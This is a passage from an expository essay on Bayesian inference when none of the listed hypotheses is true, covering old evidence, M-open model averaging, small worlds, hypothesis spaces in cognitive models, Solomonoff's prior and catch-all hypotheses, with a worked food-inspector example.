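Dividing by P(E) also hides the fact that neither hypothesis explains the result well. The posterior of 0.9999997 would have been exactly the same if both likelihoods had been a thousand times smaller. Wenmackers and Romeijn think people typically look for a new hypothesis because every listed one fits poorly, and they treat the decision to look as happening outside the probability model.

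### New theories and old evidence

Scientists are in the inspector's position whenever someone invents a theory to explain facts that are already known. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the difference in 1915, and physicists took this as strong support for the new theory.

*Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (Glymour, 1980) describes the usual Bayesian account, on which evidence supports a theory if learning the evidence raises the theory's probability. But a physicist in 1915 had long known about Mercury's orbit. She already gave it a probability of 1, so conditionalising on it would not change the probability of any theory. Philosophers trace this *problem of old evidence* to Glymour.

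In 1992 the philosopher John Earman drew attention to the other half of the difficulty, the *problem of new theories*. Wenmackers and Romeijn think this half comes first, because a theory has no probability for old evidence to raise until it has a place in the domain. Learning of a new theory can also lower confidence in an old one. A physicist who is confident in one theory and then hears of another that fits the same data equally well may reasonably become less confident in the first, though she has made no new observation on which to conditionalise.

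One reply is that she has learned something after all, namely that the new theory implies the old evidence. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed that this discovery supports the theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn have some sympathy with this approach, which fits the case of a physicist who has had a theory for years and finally works out what follows from it. But it requires the theory and its relation to the evidence to be in her domain already, so it doesn't explain how a theory gets there.

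### When the truth is missing from the list

Bayesians usually answer complaints about people's starting beliefs by saying that enough evidence will correct them. Leonard Savage proved that a person with plenty of relevant data is almost certain to become convinced of the truth. Glymour objected that the probability in this theorem is a Bayesian's credence. The theorem therefore shows that Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, which might comfort them but is "hardly grounds for conversion". It also assumes that the truth is one of the alternatives the person is considering.

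A coin shows what can happen otherwise. The coin is fair, but a gambler considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.6, and she thinks them equally probable. Each head multiplies her odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3, or 2. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 8/7, so they creep upwards. In natural logarithms, the expected gain per toss is

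½ ln 2 + ½ ln (4/7) ≈ 0.067

After 200 tosses this comes to about 13.4. If exactly 100 of them are heads, her odds are roughly 630,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. In about four out of five runs, she ends up more than 99% sure that the coin favours heads.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, analysed such cases in general and proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior probability ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the truth if the model is correct, but otherwise it may contain several hypotheses, and the posterior may keep shifting among them indefinitely.

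The posterior gathers around the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the logarithm of the true probability of each observation minus the logarithm of its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over observations. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the hypothesis of 0.6 and 0.087 for the hypothesis of 0.3. The difference, 0.067, is the rate at which the gambler's log odds grow. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior also gathers around the closest hypotheses in much richer models, again under certain conditions.

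If the gambler's hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6, they are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies her odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 200 tosses, a lead of about 14 for heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of nearly 300 to 1 one way or the other. She will at times be almost sure that the coin favours heads and at other times almost sure that it favours tails, and she can keep tossing forever without settling on either.

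### M-closed and M-open problems

Statisticians' terms for this come from a 1994 book by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. M stands for the set of models under comparison. A problem is *M-closed* if one of the models is true, though nobody knows which, and *M-open* if none is. Many writers add *M-complete*, for cases where somebody can conceive of the true model but can't include it in the set, for instance because it is too complicated. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that the definitions in use do not entirely agree, so the line between M-open and M-complete is a little blurred.

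Bayesians ordinarily combine models by averaging their predictions, weighting each model by its posterior probability. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider this appropriate for M-closed problems. In the other cases, with enough data, all the weight ends up on the closest model, as it did with the coin. They recommend *stacking*, which chooses the weights that make the combined predictions most accurate for observations not used to fit the models. With 100 heads in 200 tosses, stacking would give one third of the weight to 0.3 and two thirds to 0.6. The combined probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.5, which is correct, although both models are false. Unlike posterior probabilities, these weights are not credences that a model is true.

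In a blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Aki Vehtari, a member of that team, writes that he thinks M-closed problems are rare and mostly trusts none of his models. Before he compares them, he checks each one against the data and discards those that fit badly. A check like that would let the gambler reject the hypothesis that her coin lands heads 60% of the time, since such a coin gives 100 heads or fewer in 200 tosses only about once in 400 runs. It would not show that the coin is fair.

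In the discussion below the post, a reader asked why anyone would spread probabilities that add up to 1 over models that are all wrong. A member of the team agreed that this "seems strange" but said that it is mathematically possible and that some people recommend it. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, reports the same tension as the main objection to averaging over models in M-open problems. Andrew Gelman, another team member, wrote that M-closed is almost never even approximately true but that the concept, like the normal distribution, is useful for developing methods and intuition. Another reader suggested that the probabilities measure how well each model does relative to the others that someone has thought of so far. On that interpretation it makes sense for them to add up to 1, but a probability of 0.99 no longer means that the model is probably true.

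The distinction between M-closed and M-open problems applies both to the people cognitive scientists study and to the scientists' own models. A person guessing the rule in a number game may or may not have the right rule among the hypotheses she considers. In either case, a psychologist comparing several models of how she guesses almost certainly has an M-open problem, meaning that none of the models is exactly true.

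### Savage's small worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a revision of his 1954 book, defines a state of the world as a description "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A person with a full list of states could decide, once and for all, what to do in every contingency. Savage summed up this ideal in the proverb "Look before you leap". He thought it was "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its logical extreme, because nobody could follow it even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess.

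So Savage restricted the theory to small worlds. He could give no criteria for choosing one, and doubted that anyone could state fully general principles for doing so. He relied on judgement and experience, and thought that in practice people largely agreed on the choice.

In Savage's technical sense, a "small world" ignores some distinctions between states but still covers every possibility. Economists and philosophers often use the term more broadly, for any decision with a short list of possibilities. In one of Savage's examples, someone cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, so her world has two states, good and rotten. "The brown egg is rotten" corresponds to 2,048 states of the whole dozen, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other 11 eggs. Savage mentions leaving states out altogether only as something that may be useful when a person regards them as virtually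 impossible. The householder who forgot about raccoons left out part of her world, which doesn't make it small by his definition.

His remedy for ignorance has the same limit. A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette should list four states instead of two, to cover both possible answers. This works only if the cook has thought of the question. Steele and Stefánsson give an example based on a real episode in Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. It never occurs to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The real moth wiped out the cactus, but some other animals that Australians introduced to control pests turned out badly.

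Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage needed the restriction to small worlds. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent. To make them consistent, she has to ask what she would believe after each piece of evidence she might receive, notice where her gut feelings conflict, and revise them. Savage did something like this when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a puzzle about gambles were inconsistent. A person can complete this process in a small enough world, but not in science, because nobody can guess which states later scientists will think worth distinguishing.

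Binmore complains that economists adopted Bayesian decision theory and dropped the restriction. He compares them to people who apply plane geometry to huge triangles on the earth's surface. He would keep the theory as a modelling tool and give up only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide.

### Do proofs of rationality settle the matter?

A defender may answer that probability is the only option, because several theorems show that rational credences must obey its laws. The best-known is by the physicist Richard Cox, who proved in 1946 that if someone attaches numbers to propositions and updates them in ways that meet certain conditions, the numbers will behave as probabilities. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013), the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote with Marcus, grants the conditions for the sake of argument. He objects that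 Cox and the others proved only that some probabilistic model exists, without showing which one or that it would be useful.

He imagines an experiment in which people who know nothing about the Catholic Church see photographs of priests, all of them men, and judge how likely it is that all 400,000 priests are male. One model gives a prior probability of 0.1 to "all male" and 0.1 to "all female", and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After 11 photographs, the probability of "all male" is 0.6. Another model treats each priest as an independent toss of a fair coin, so the photographs give no information about the other priests. This second model is absurd for priests but nearly right for babies born in Brazil last year, for whom the first model is absurd. Both models obey the laws of probability, so Cox's theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

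Davis also argues that a sensible person who saw one Brazilian boy after another would soon decide that the photographs were not a random sample, and that the experimenter was lying, mistaken or insane. Like the inspector with her strips, she would begin to doubt the test. Davis accepts that a modeller can add the possibility of a biased sample to the model and give it a prior. But Cox's theorem concerns the credences a person has, and does not require her to have thought of that possibility.

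### Comparisons that survive

The inspector can keep part of her result. Wenmackers and Romeijn show that the unknown quantities cancel when she compares two hypotheses that are both on her list:

P(dirty | E) ÷ P(clean | E) = [P(dirty) × P(E | dirty)] ÷ [P(clean) × P(E | clean)]

P(E) appears in both posteriors, so it cancels in their ratio, which therefore doesn't depend on what she doesn't know about unstated explanations. A dirty kitchen remains 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one whether she reserves none, 1% or 90% of her probability for them. The gambler's odds are unaffected for the same reason. Her data do favour 0.6 over 0.3, and she goes wrong only when she turns the odds into credences that add up to 1. In the number game, four powers of two favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1, whatever other rules a player has missed.

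Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that this makes Bayesian conclusions conditional. The conclusions apply to someone who supposes for the moment, without committing herself, that the truth is on her list. That may be enough for a psychologist who only wants to know which of two models better predicts people's answers. But the inspector has to decide whether to close the restaurant, so she needs the probability that the kitchen is dirty. That probability could be 1.6% even if the odds of a dirty kitchen over a clean one are 3.2 million to 1.

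## Can the hypothesis space be made large enough to hold everything?

The food inspector could not come to believe that the strips were contaminated because that possibility was not among her hypotheses. A defender of Bayesian models can answer that her hypothesis space was too small. A modeller might add a catch-all hypothesis for whatever she had left out, or let people assemble a new model for each situation, but the boldest answer is to include every hypothesis from the start. Probability theory allows infinitely many hypotheses to each have a positive probability, as long as the probabilities add up to 1, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do.

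The defender accepts that nobody could consider such a space all at once. The householder considers hers bit by bit. When she first thinks of raccoons, that hypothesis already has a prior in the model. Conditionalisation then works as usual, because no probability has to rise from zero.

### Latent and explicit hypotheses

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, compares a learner to an English typewriter with endless paper. The typewriter can produce *The Tempest*, but not a Russian poem or a painting by Vermeer. Perfors calls everything it could type the *latent hypothesis space*, and the pages typed so far the *explicit hypothesis space*. The learner can test and compare only explicit hypotheses. Having a new idea means moving a hypothesis from the latent space to the explicit one, and learning never adds to the latent space.

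Perfors argues that no learner can do more than this, though it may not sound like learning. Any explanation of how an entirely new hypothesis gets into the latent space would have to describe some process, and everything that process could produce would make up a larger latent space, also fixed in advance. The only exception would be a hypothesis that popped up at random, for no reason anyone could state. Perfors concludes that every learner, human or machine, has a built-in hypothesis space in the same sense as a Bayesian model. Even a neural network has one, which follows from its architecture and learning rule although nobody writes it down. She would rather ask how large a learner's space is and how strongly the prior favours some parts of it.

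Her argument also responds to a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1975. As Carey (2014) explains in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, Fodor argued that all learning consists of testing hypotheses, and that people can only build hypotheses about a new concept out of concepts they already have. But most concepts expressed by a single word, such as "dog", cannot be built out of others, so he concluded that nobody can learn them and they must be innate. He accepted this conclusion even for "carburettor".

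Perfors calls Fodor's point true but trivial. If having a concept means that the brain could represent it, all our concepts are innate, but little follows from that. If it means being able to think with the concept now, people gain concepts all the time by rearranging the components that make up hypotheses. Those components need not be concepts anyone could put into words.

Carey, a developmental psychologist, rejects the premise that all learning is hypothesis testing. Indigo buntings, which migrate by the stars, learn as nestlings which part of the sky is north by finding the point around which the stars turn. In planetarium experiments, researchers made the sky turn around an arbitrary point, and the birds later used that point to steer. A bunting could therefore learn to treat any of a very large number of star patterns as north. But it never compares them, and none of them is in its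 mind until the learning mechanism has settled on one. Carey thinks calling these patterns a hypothesis space is "wildly misleading".

Perfors could reply that the mechanism still fixes what the bird can learn. Carey would agree, since she says that researchers can and do map the possible outputs of such mechanisms. She also grants that people "possess" every concept they could ever acquire, but finds this sense of the word empty, much as Perfors finds Fodor's point trivial, so the two disagree less than it seems. But the Bayesian reply also needs a probability for each latent hypothesis, and it is unclear whose credence that would be. The householder will pay $100 for tickets on the cat and the wind together. If a model gives 0.05 to a raccoon that she hasn't thought of, its probabilities imply that she should pay no more than $95. They are therefore not her credences, though they may describe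 what she would believe if she had searched the whole space.

### Room for new categories

A naturalist collecting beetles on an unfamiliar island doesn't know how many species live there. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases in 1838, when the usual theory assumed a known list of types. Zabell (1991) connects De Morgan's rule with the sampling of species problem in statistics.

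Cognitive scientists often use a newer tool, the *Chinese restaurant process*. The restaurant has infinitely many tables, which stand for categories, and the customers are the objects to be sorted. Each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there. After n customers, the probability that the next one starts a new table is

P(new table) = α/(n + α)

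where α is a positive number that the modeller chooses or estimates. If α is 1 and nine customers occupy two tables, six at one and three at the other, the tenth joins the larger table with probability 6/10 and the smaller with 3/10, and starts a new one with 1/10. New tables become rarer but never stop. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011), the expected number of occupied tables is roughly α times the natural logarithm of the number of customers, so with α at 1 it is about 7 after a thousand customers and 14 after a million. Anderson's model of categories, which has the parameter c, uses the same rule with α equal to (1 − c)/c.

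Unlike the inspector, a model that uses this process can conclude that an observation probably has a new cause. Suppose the householder has traced six earlier noises to the cat and three to the wind, so her priors for the tenth are 0.6 for the cat, 0.3 for the wind and 0.1 for a new cause. The tenth is a heavy thump, which has a probability of 0.01 if the cat or the wind made it and 0.1 if the cause is new. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.006, 0.003 and 0.010, so the posterior probability of a new cause is 0.010/0.019, or about 53%.

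The figure of 0.1 for a thump from an unknown cause is the kind of figure the inspector lacked for her positive tests. The model gets it from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of every set of properties that a new category might have. If the model describes noises by their loudness and length, the base distribution covers every combination of the two. The modeller has therefore specified in advance everything that an unknown cause could be like.

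So a new table is another instance of a known kind. The tutorial applies the process to people's reaction times, where each category represents a mental process that produced some of them. The data can show that there were probably four processes rather than three. Times recorded by a faulty button might also get their own category, but the model cannot distinguish a faulty button from a slow thought. Similarly, the householder would learn that there was a third, louder source of noise, but not that it was an animal or that it wanted the contents of her bins. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Biomedical Data Analysis* (2017) derives the process by taking a model with a fixed number of categories and letting that number go to infinity, which shows that all the categories have the same form.

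### A grammar that generates hypotheses

A *language of thought*, a term that Fodor made popular, offers more variety. It is a supposed mental language with basic symbols, called *primitives*, and rules for combining them. A modeller who uses one chooses the primitives instead of listing hypotheses, and the rules generate every hypothesis that the primitives can express. "Powers of two, except 4 and 32", which Tenenbaum kept off his list for the number game, would be in the space if the language had primitives for "power", "except" and the numbers. It would take more symbols than "powers of two", and modellers usually give longer expressions lower priors.

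*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) uses this method to model how children learn to count. Two-year-olds can often recite the number words up to six or beyond without knowing what they mean. Over about a year they learn "one", then "two", then "three" and sometimes "four". A child who knows only "one" and "two" will hand over a random handful when someone asks for three. Then, at about three and a half, children work out the meanings of all the remaining words on their list at once.

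The model has 15 primitives. Some recognise sets of exactly one, two or three things. Others combine sets or take things out of them, express "and", "or", "not" and "if", or find the next word in the memorised list. One allows *recursion*, which means that a program can use itself as a step. A hypothesis is any program, built from these, that takes a set of things and returns a number word. The space is infinite, and it includes these two programs:

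- If the set has one thing, say "one". If it has two, say "two". If it has three, say "three". Otherwise, give no answer.
- If the set has one thing, say "one". Otherwise, take one thing away, run this program on the rest, and say the next word in the list.

The recursive program can count. Given three ducks, it sets aside two, one at a time, and assigns the word "one" to the last. It then moves up the list of number words by one for each duck it set aside, ending at "three".

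The prior favours short programs that reuse their parts, with an extra penalty for recursion. For the likelihood, Piantadosi and colleagues assumed that adults usually, but not always, use the right word. With their typical settings and a list of ten words, an example has probability 0.775 under a program that gives the word the child heard, 0.1 under one that gives no answer, and 0.025 under one that gives a different word, so giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. The examples were simulated, with each number word as common as it is in real speech to small children, where "one" is by far the most frequent.

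With few examples, the most probable program handles only the word "one". Programs that also handle "two" and "three" overtake it, and then the recursive program suddenly overtakes them, because only it explains the larger sets. The exact timing depends on the penalty for recursion, which nobody has measured. Without the penalty, the recursive program takes over right after "one", which is too early. But the stages appear in the right order over a range of penalties spanning 19 orders of magnitude.

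The computer searched only part of the space. It changed small pieces of a program, kept or rejected each change according to the resulting probabilities, and repeated this a million times. To calculate the posterior, Piantadosi and colleagues then treated about 11,000 of the best programs as the complete list. This is a reasonable approximation, since other programs would have had very little probability, but it means they divided by the total for a closed set of alternatives, even though the space was infinite.

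Piantadosi and colleagues' model was meant to answer an objection raised by Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*. A child who knows only the first few number words has evidence that fits many systems, including one in which the numbers start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. Rips and colleagues argued that she could learn the ordinary numbers only if she already had something equivalent. The model can represent circular systems, but their programs are longer than the counting program and fit ordinary speech worse. When Piantadosi and colleagues gave it data in which six things are "one" again, it learned a circular system. They first had to steer the search towards certain recursive programs, so a hypothesis can be in the space and still be hard to find.

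In their reply, *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2013), the critics pointed out that the model starts with 15 hand-picked primitives and only recombines them, which is what Fodor thought learning amounted to. They added that its final state is still compatible with numbers that stop at ten, or that loop from ten back to one. Piantadosi and colleagues had already conceded that their model does not explain how children learn that the list of number words never repeats.

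Some evidence also suggests that children don't learn to count the way the model does. In the model, the counting program becomes probable only by explaining larger sets, so extra practice with one, two and three should not bring the leap forward. Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, cite a 2020 experiment in which it did. Carey adds the case of Alex, an African grey parrot who could use the words "one" to "six" for sets of that size. Alex learned the names of the numerals 7 and 8, and that 8 is a bigger number than 7 and 7 than 6, but nobody had shown him sets of seven or eight things labelled with those names. When experimenters asked him which colour of blocks there were seven or eight of, he was right 11 times out of 12. The counting model learns from pairings of number words with sets, which Alex never saw for seven and eight. One parrot with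 30 years of training is weak evidence about children, but the experiment with children points the same way. Neither result counts against Bayesian models in general.

### Can the primitives themselves be learned?

Carey's broader objection is to the choice of primitives. A three-year-old knows much more than the 15 primitives in the model, and including all of it would have made the number of combinations unmanageable. By deciding what was relevant, the modellers had already solved much of the problem.

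Piantadosi and colleagues think that combining a few primitives is enough to produce new concepts. If the mind is a kind of computer, a language that can express every possible computation can express every concept, even "bureaucrat". This responds to Fodor's puzzle as Perfors does, by placing the concept in the latent hypothesis space.

In another type of model, the stock of primitives grows. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) describes a learner that stores concepts it has built and reuses them as single units. Anything it stores was already expressible, so the latent space stays the same, but ideas that needed a long expression now need a short one and are easier to reach. The order of the evidence also affects which concepts the learner ends up with. Conditionalisation on a fixed space gives the same posterior in any order, so a model like this departs from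 ideal Bayesian reasoning to better match a person with limited resources.

Carey thinks that people can acquire primitive concepts that are not combinations of other concepts. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can remember what it looked like and form the concept "same kind as that", without defining it as a large hopping animal with a pouch. She can keep this concept even if she later finds that most of her beliefs about kangaroos were wrong. The concept depends on seeing the animal, so no grammar in her head could have produced it beforehand. But she already understood that animals come in kinds, so she had a place for the new concept. For harder cases such as number, Carey holds that children first learn words as empty placeholders and then give them meaning by analogy with things they understand.

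Das and colleagues turned this proposal into a computer model. They say that earlier models never answered Fodor because those models built in whatever the learner would need. In theirs, a child who can picture sets of up to about four things notices that each successive word in the counting list means one more thing. She then invents a new type of representation, in which five is "one more than four" and needs no picture. But the program searches a space of 75 candidate systems that already includes the stages psychologists have seen in children. The account also assumes a general, infinite background grammar, which supplies the new type. The type is therefore new to the child's ideas about number but already available in the grammar, as Perfors's argument predicts.

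### Every computable hypothesis

A modeller can avoid choosing concepts by including every hypothesis that a computer program could express. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published such a prior in 1964. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a sequence of data, and a program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold. To predict what comes next, the modeller discards the programs whose output contradicts the data so far and adds up the weights of the rest.

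*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists as one strength of Solomonoff's prior that it can give general laws a positive probability. If someone spreads her credence evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, "all ravens are black" is a single point among infinitely many and has a probability of zero, which no number of black ravens can raise. Solomonoff's prior gives it a positive weight because "print 'black' forever" is a short program.

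Nobody can calculate this prior, because that would require knowing what every program prints, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. The prior also depends on the choice of computer. A machine with a built-in command for raccoons would give raccoon hypotheses shorter programs than a machine without one. Enough data will outweigh the difference, but people often have to reason from a handful of observations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations don't solve the problem. They do not always converge on the same predictions, so using one gives up the universality that made the prior attractive.

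The philosopher Hilary Putnam had found a deeper obstacle while criticising Rudolf Carnap's logic of induction, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) recounts. For any computable method of prediction, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the next digit is always the one the method considers less probable, or 0 if it considers both equally probable. A computer can produce this sequence by running the method, so the sequence is computable, but the method never gives the correct next digit more than a 50% chance. No computable method can therefore eventually learn every computable pattern. If human reasoning is computable, there are patterns that a person will never detect, however large her hypothesis space. Less ambitious methods can still be very good, but Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that powerful computable ones must also be highly complex.

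No person could reason as Solomonoff's prior prescribes. The prior might still serve as an ideal at Marr's computational level, but because nobody can calculate it, it gives psychologists no predictions to compare with people's answers.

### Does infinite mean open?

An infinite set can still leave out a great deal, just as the even numbers leave out every odd number. Suppose the gambler with the coin now has infinitely many hypotheses, one for every probability of heads from 0 to 1, and gives them equal weight. A machine controls the coin so that heads and tails strictly alternate. After 1,000 tosses she will be confident that the probability of heads is very close to one half, and she will still give the next toss about a 50% chance of heads, although anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict it with certainty. More data will not correct this, because all her hypotheses treat the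 tosses as independent.

An infinite space is therefore a closed set of alternatives if the modeller divides all the probability among its members, as the three constructions do. Perfors's latent space is also closed, but by definition it includes everything the learner could ever represent, so it can't lack anything that might later occur to her. It still lacks the truth if she cannot represent it.

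This makes the reply convincing for the householder, who knew about raccoons and needed only to think of them. Her problem becomes one of search, and psychologists can study how people search. The reply helps much less with new scientific theories. A modeller today can give a physicist of 1859 a small prior for general relativity, but only because the modeller has heard of it. A grammar rich enough to express all of physics would have included the theory even then, along with endlessly many others. The physicist would still have had to find it, and every hypothesis added to the space makes that search longer.

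## Can a catch-all hypothesis stand in for what nobody has thought of?

A simpler way to complete a list of hypotheses is to end it with "something else". If the householder adds the hypothesis that neither the cat nor the wind made the noise, her three hypotheses cover every case, including the raccoon she hasn't thought of. She can add this catch-all hypothesis without searching a vast space. The difficulty is that Bayes' rule needs a prior and a likelihood for it.

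### From Shimony to Earman

In a discussion published in 1962, and again in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard objected to Savage that probabilities add up to 1 only if someone has taken every possibility into account. He thought nobody could list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Savage had already mentioned a catch-all in the same discussion, and in 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony made it part of a theory of scientific reasoning. Shimony wanted scientists to divide their credence among the hypotheses that somebody had seriously proposed, and to add a catch-all as a mark of open-mindedness. He advised against giving the catch-all a number, so the probabilities would hold only within a single investigation, which he described as having its own "local" universe of discourse.

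The philosopher John Earman considered what happens if the catch-all does have a probability. In his 1992 book on Bayesianism, he described it as "a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories". Suppose the householder gives 0.54 to the cat, 0.36 to the wind and 0.10 to something else. When she thinks of raccoons, she can give them 0.04 of the 0.10 and leave 0.06 for whatever she still hasn't thought of. Earman called this "shaving off" the new hypothesis from the catch-all, and it doesn't change the probabilities of the cat and the wind.

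He had two doubts about the method. The first was that it leaves less and less probability for new hypotheses. If each one takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.0001, and later ones may start too low to have a realistic chance of acceptance. The second was that shaving off leaves the probabilities of older theories unchanged, whereas a scientific revolution lowers them. Einstein's special theory of relativity reduced physicists' confidence in the rival theories of Hendrik Lorentz and Max Abraham, partly by changing what physicists considered possible.

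### Leaving the number blank

Wenmackers and Romeijn follow Shimony in refusing to give the catch-all a number, and work out what can still be calculated. In what they call the *vocal* version, every calculation includes the catch-all's prior, τ, and its likelihood, x, both left unspecified. The prior lies between 0 and 1, and the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if none of the stated hypotheses is true. They multiply the priors of the stated hypotheses by 1 − τ so that all the priors sum to 1.

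The food inspector considered a clean kitchen and a dirty one equally probable, so each now has a prior of ½(1 − τ). The probability of her five positive tests becomes

P(E) = ½(1 − τ) × 10⁻¹⁰ + ½(1 − τ) × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ + τx

and the probability that the kitchen is dirty becomes

P(dirty | E) = ½(1 − τ) × 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ P(E)

She cannot calculate this because it contains both unknowns. In the odds of a dirty kitchen over a clean one, P(E) cancels as before, and so does 1 − τ.

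| Quantity | What the inspector can calculate |
|---|---|
| Odds of a dirty kitchen over a clean one | 3.2 million to 1 |
| Probability of a dirty kitchen, supposing it is either clean or dirty | 0.9999997 |
| Probability of five positives under each stated hypothesis | 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Probability of a dirty kitchen, without that supposition | Unknown |
| Probability that neither stated hypothesis is true | Unknown |
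| Effect of the tests on the probability of a dirty kitchen | Unknown, even whether it rose or fell |

In the last row, 1% is reserved for unlisted explanations. The probability of a dirty kitchen was 49.5% before the tests and could be anything from 1.6% to nearly 100% after them. So a person who leaves τ and x blank cannot always say whether her evidence supports a hypothesis.

The *silent* version leaves out τ and x. Every probability is conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true, and the inspector's calculations look the same as they did before she had a catch-all. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she gives it a probability p, given the evidence she already has, and multiplies the others by 1 − p. The method doesn't specify p, so she could choose it without looking at the five tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn complain that the old evidence may then have no effect.

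They therefore recommend a mixture, in which a person uses the silent version while her list of hypotheses stays the same and switches to the vocal version when she adds one. She then gives the new hypothesis the prior it would have had before the evidence came in, and recalculates everything with Bayes' rule.

### The end of the inspector's case

This lets the inspector take contaminated strips seriously. She thought of them only after the tests, but she can ask how probable she would have found them beforehand. Suppose she gives all three hypotheses equal weight.

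| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of five positives | Posterior with two hypotheses | Posterior with three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 1/3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Dirty kitchen | 1/3 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9999997 | 0.0003 |
| Contaminated strips | 1/3 | 1 | Not on the list | 0.9997 |

All the posteriors are calculated on the assumption that the truth is on the list. Contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen, although she hasn't ordered another dish. A dirty kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one, but the combined probability of the two has fallen from 1 to about 0.0003.

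The description of the evidence has changed too. She had recorded that five dishes were infected, but now she can say only that they appeared infected. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that scientists should keep their raw data, because a new hypothesis may change what the data mean.

The figure of 0.9997 depends on the equal priors. If the inspector thinks that one set of strips in 1,000 is contaminated, the posterior probability of contamination is 0.86. If she thinks one in 10,000 is, it is 0.38, and a dirty kitchen is more probable. Wenmackers and Romeijn do not object to choosing a prior after the fact, since the inspector can still consult base rates, such as how often other inspectors have had faulty strips. No such records exist for a new theory in physics.

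The result also depends on which hypotheses are listed. A single infected sauce might have gone into all five dishes, which would make five positives as certain as contaminated strips would. If the inspector adds this as a fourth equally weighted hypothesis, the strips and the sauce each get almost exactly one half, and only contaminated strips would be a reason to leave the restaurant open. Wenmackers and Romeijn's catch-all includes the sauce hypothesis, because it contains every possible assignment of probabilities to the test results that no stated hypothesis covers, including those in which one dish's result depends on another's. But it could not have included a new kind of observation, such as a genetic test that nobody had yet invented, and they leave such changes to later work.

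They accept that their method delivers only conditional beliefs. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, defends them by pointing out that other methods do no better. A method without a catch-all may produce definite probabilities, but these still measure how plausible the listed hypotheses are relative to each other, so the extra precision is only apparent. This is fair as a comparison of methods, but it doesn't help the inspector decide whether to close the restaurant.

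### Can anyone put a number on the catch-all?

Romanovskiy also asks whether it was right to leave τ and x blank. Scientists judge the initial plausibility of a theory partly by its simplicity, its scope and its fit with other theories, and nobody can judge these without knowing what the theory says. The philosopher Patrick Maher replied in 1995 that people can have opinions about theories nobody has thought of yet. For example, he might think it unlikely that the next theory will be simpler than the present ones, or prefer a bet that pays a dollar if it is false to one that pays a dollar if it is true. Romanovskiy doubts that anyone has such opinions about the seventh theory from now. Nobody knows how many theories a catch-all contains, either.

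The history of science sometimes helps in setting the catch-all's prior. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory of what matter is made of while failing to think of a better one, which is a reason to give "none of the present theories" a high prior. But Romanovskiy doubts that this extends to questions such as where syphilis came from. Historians are considering whether it was native to Europe, arrived from the Americas, or evolved in Europe from an American ancestor. Past failures in physics are little evidence of whether that list is complete.

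The likelihood under the catch-all is even harder to find, though in some cases it is easy. In an example Romanovskiy takes from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, Mary has a positive pregnancy test, and the only stated hypothesis is that she is pregnant. The catch-all is that she isn't, so the likelihood is the test's false-positive rate, which the manufacturer can measure. But the stated hypothesis could instead be the Standard Model, physicists' current theory of particles, and the evidence a certain rare decay in the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist would then need to know what all the unknown rivals of the Standard Model predict about that decay to find the likelihood.

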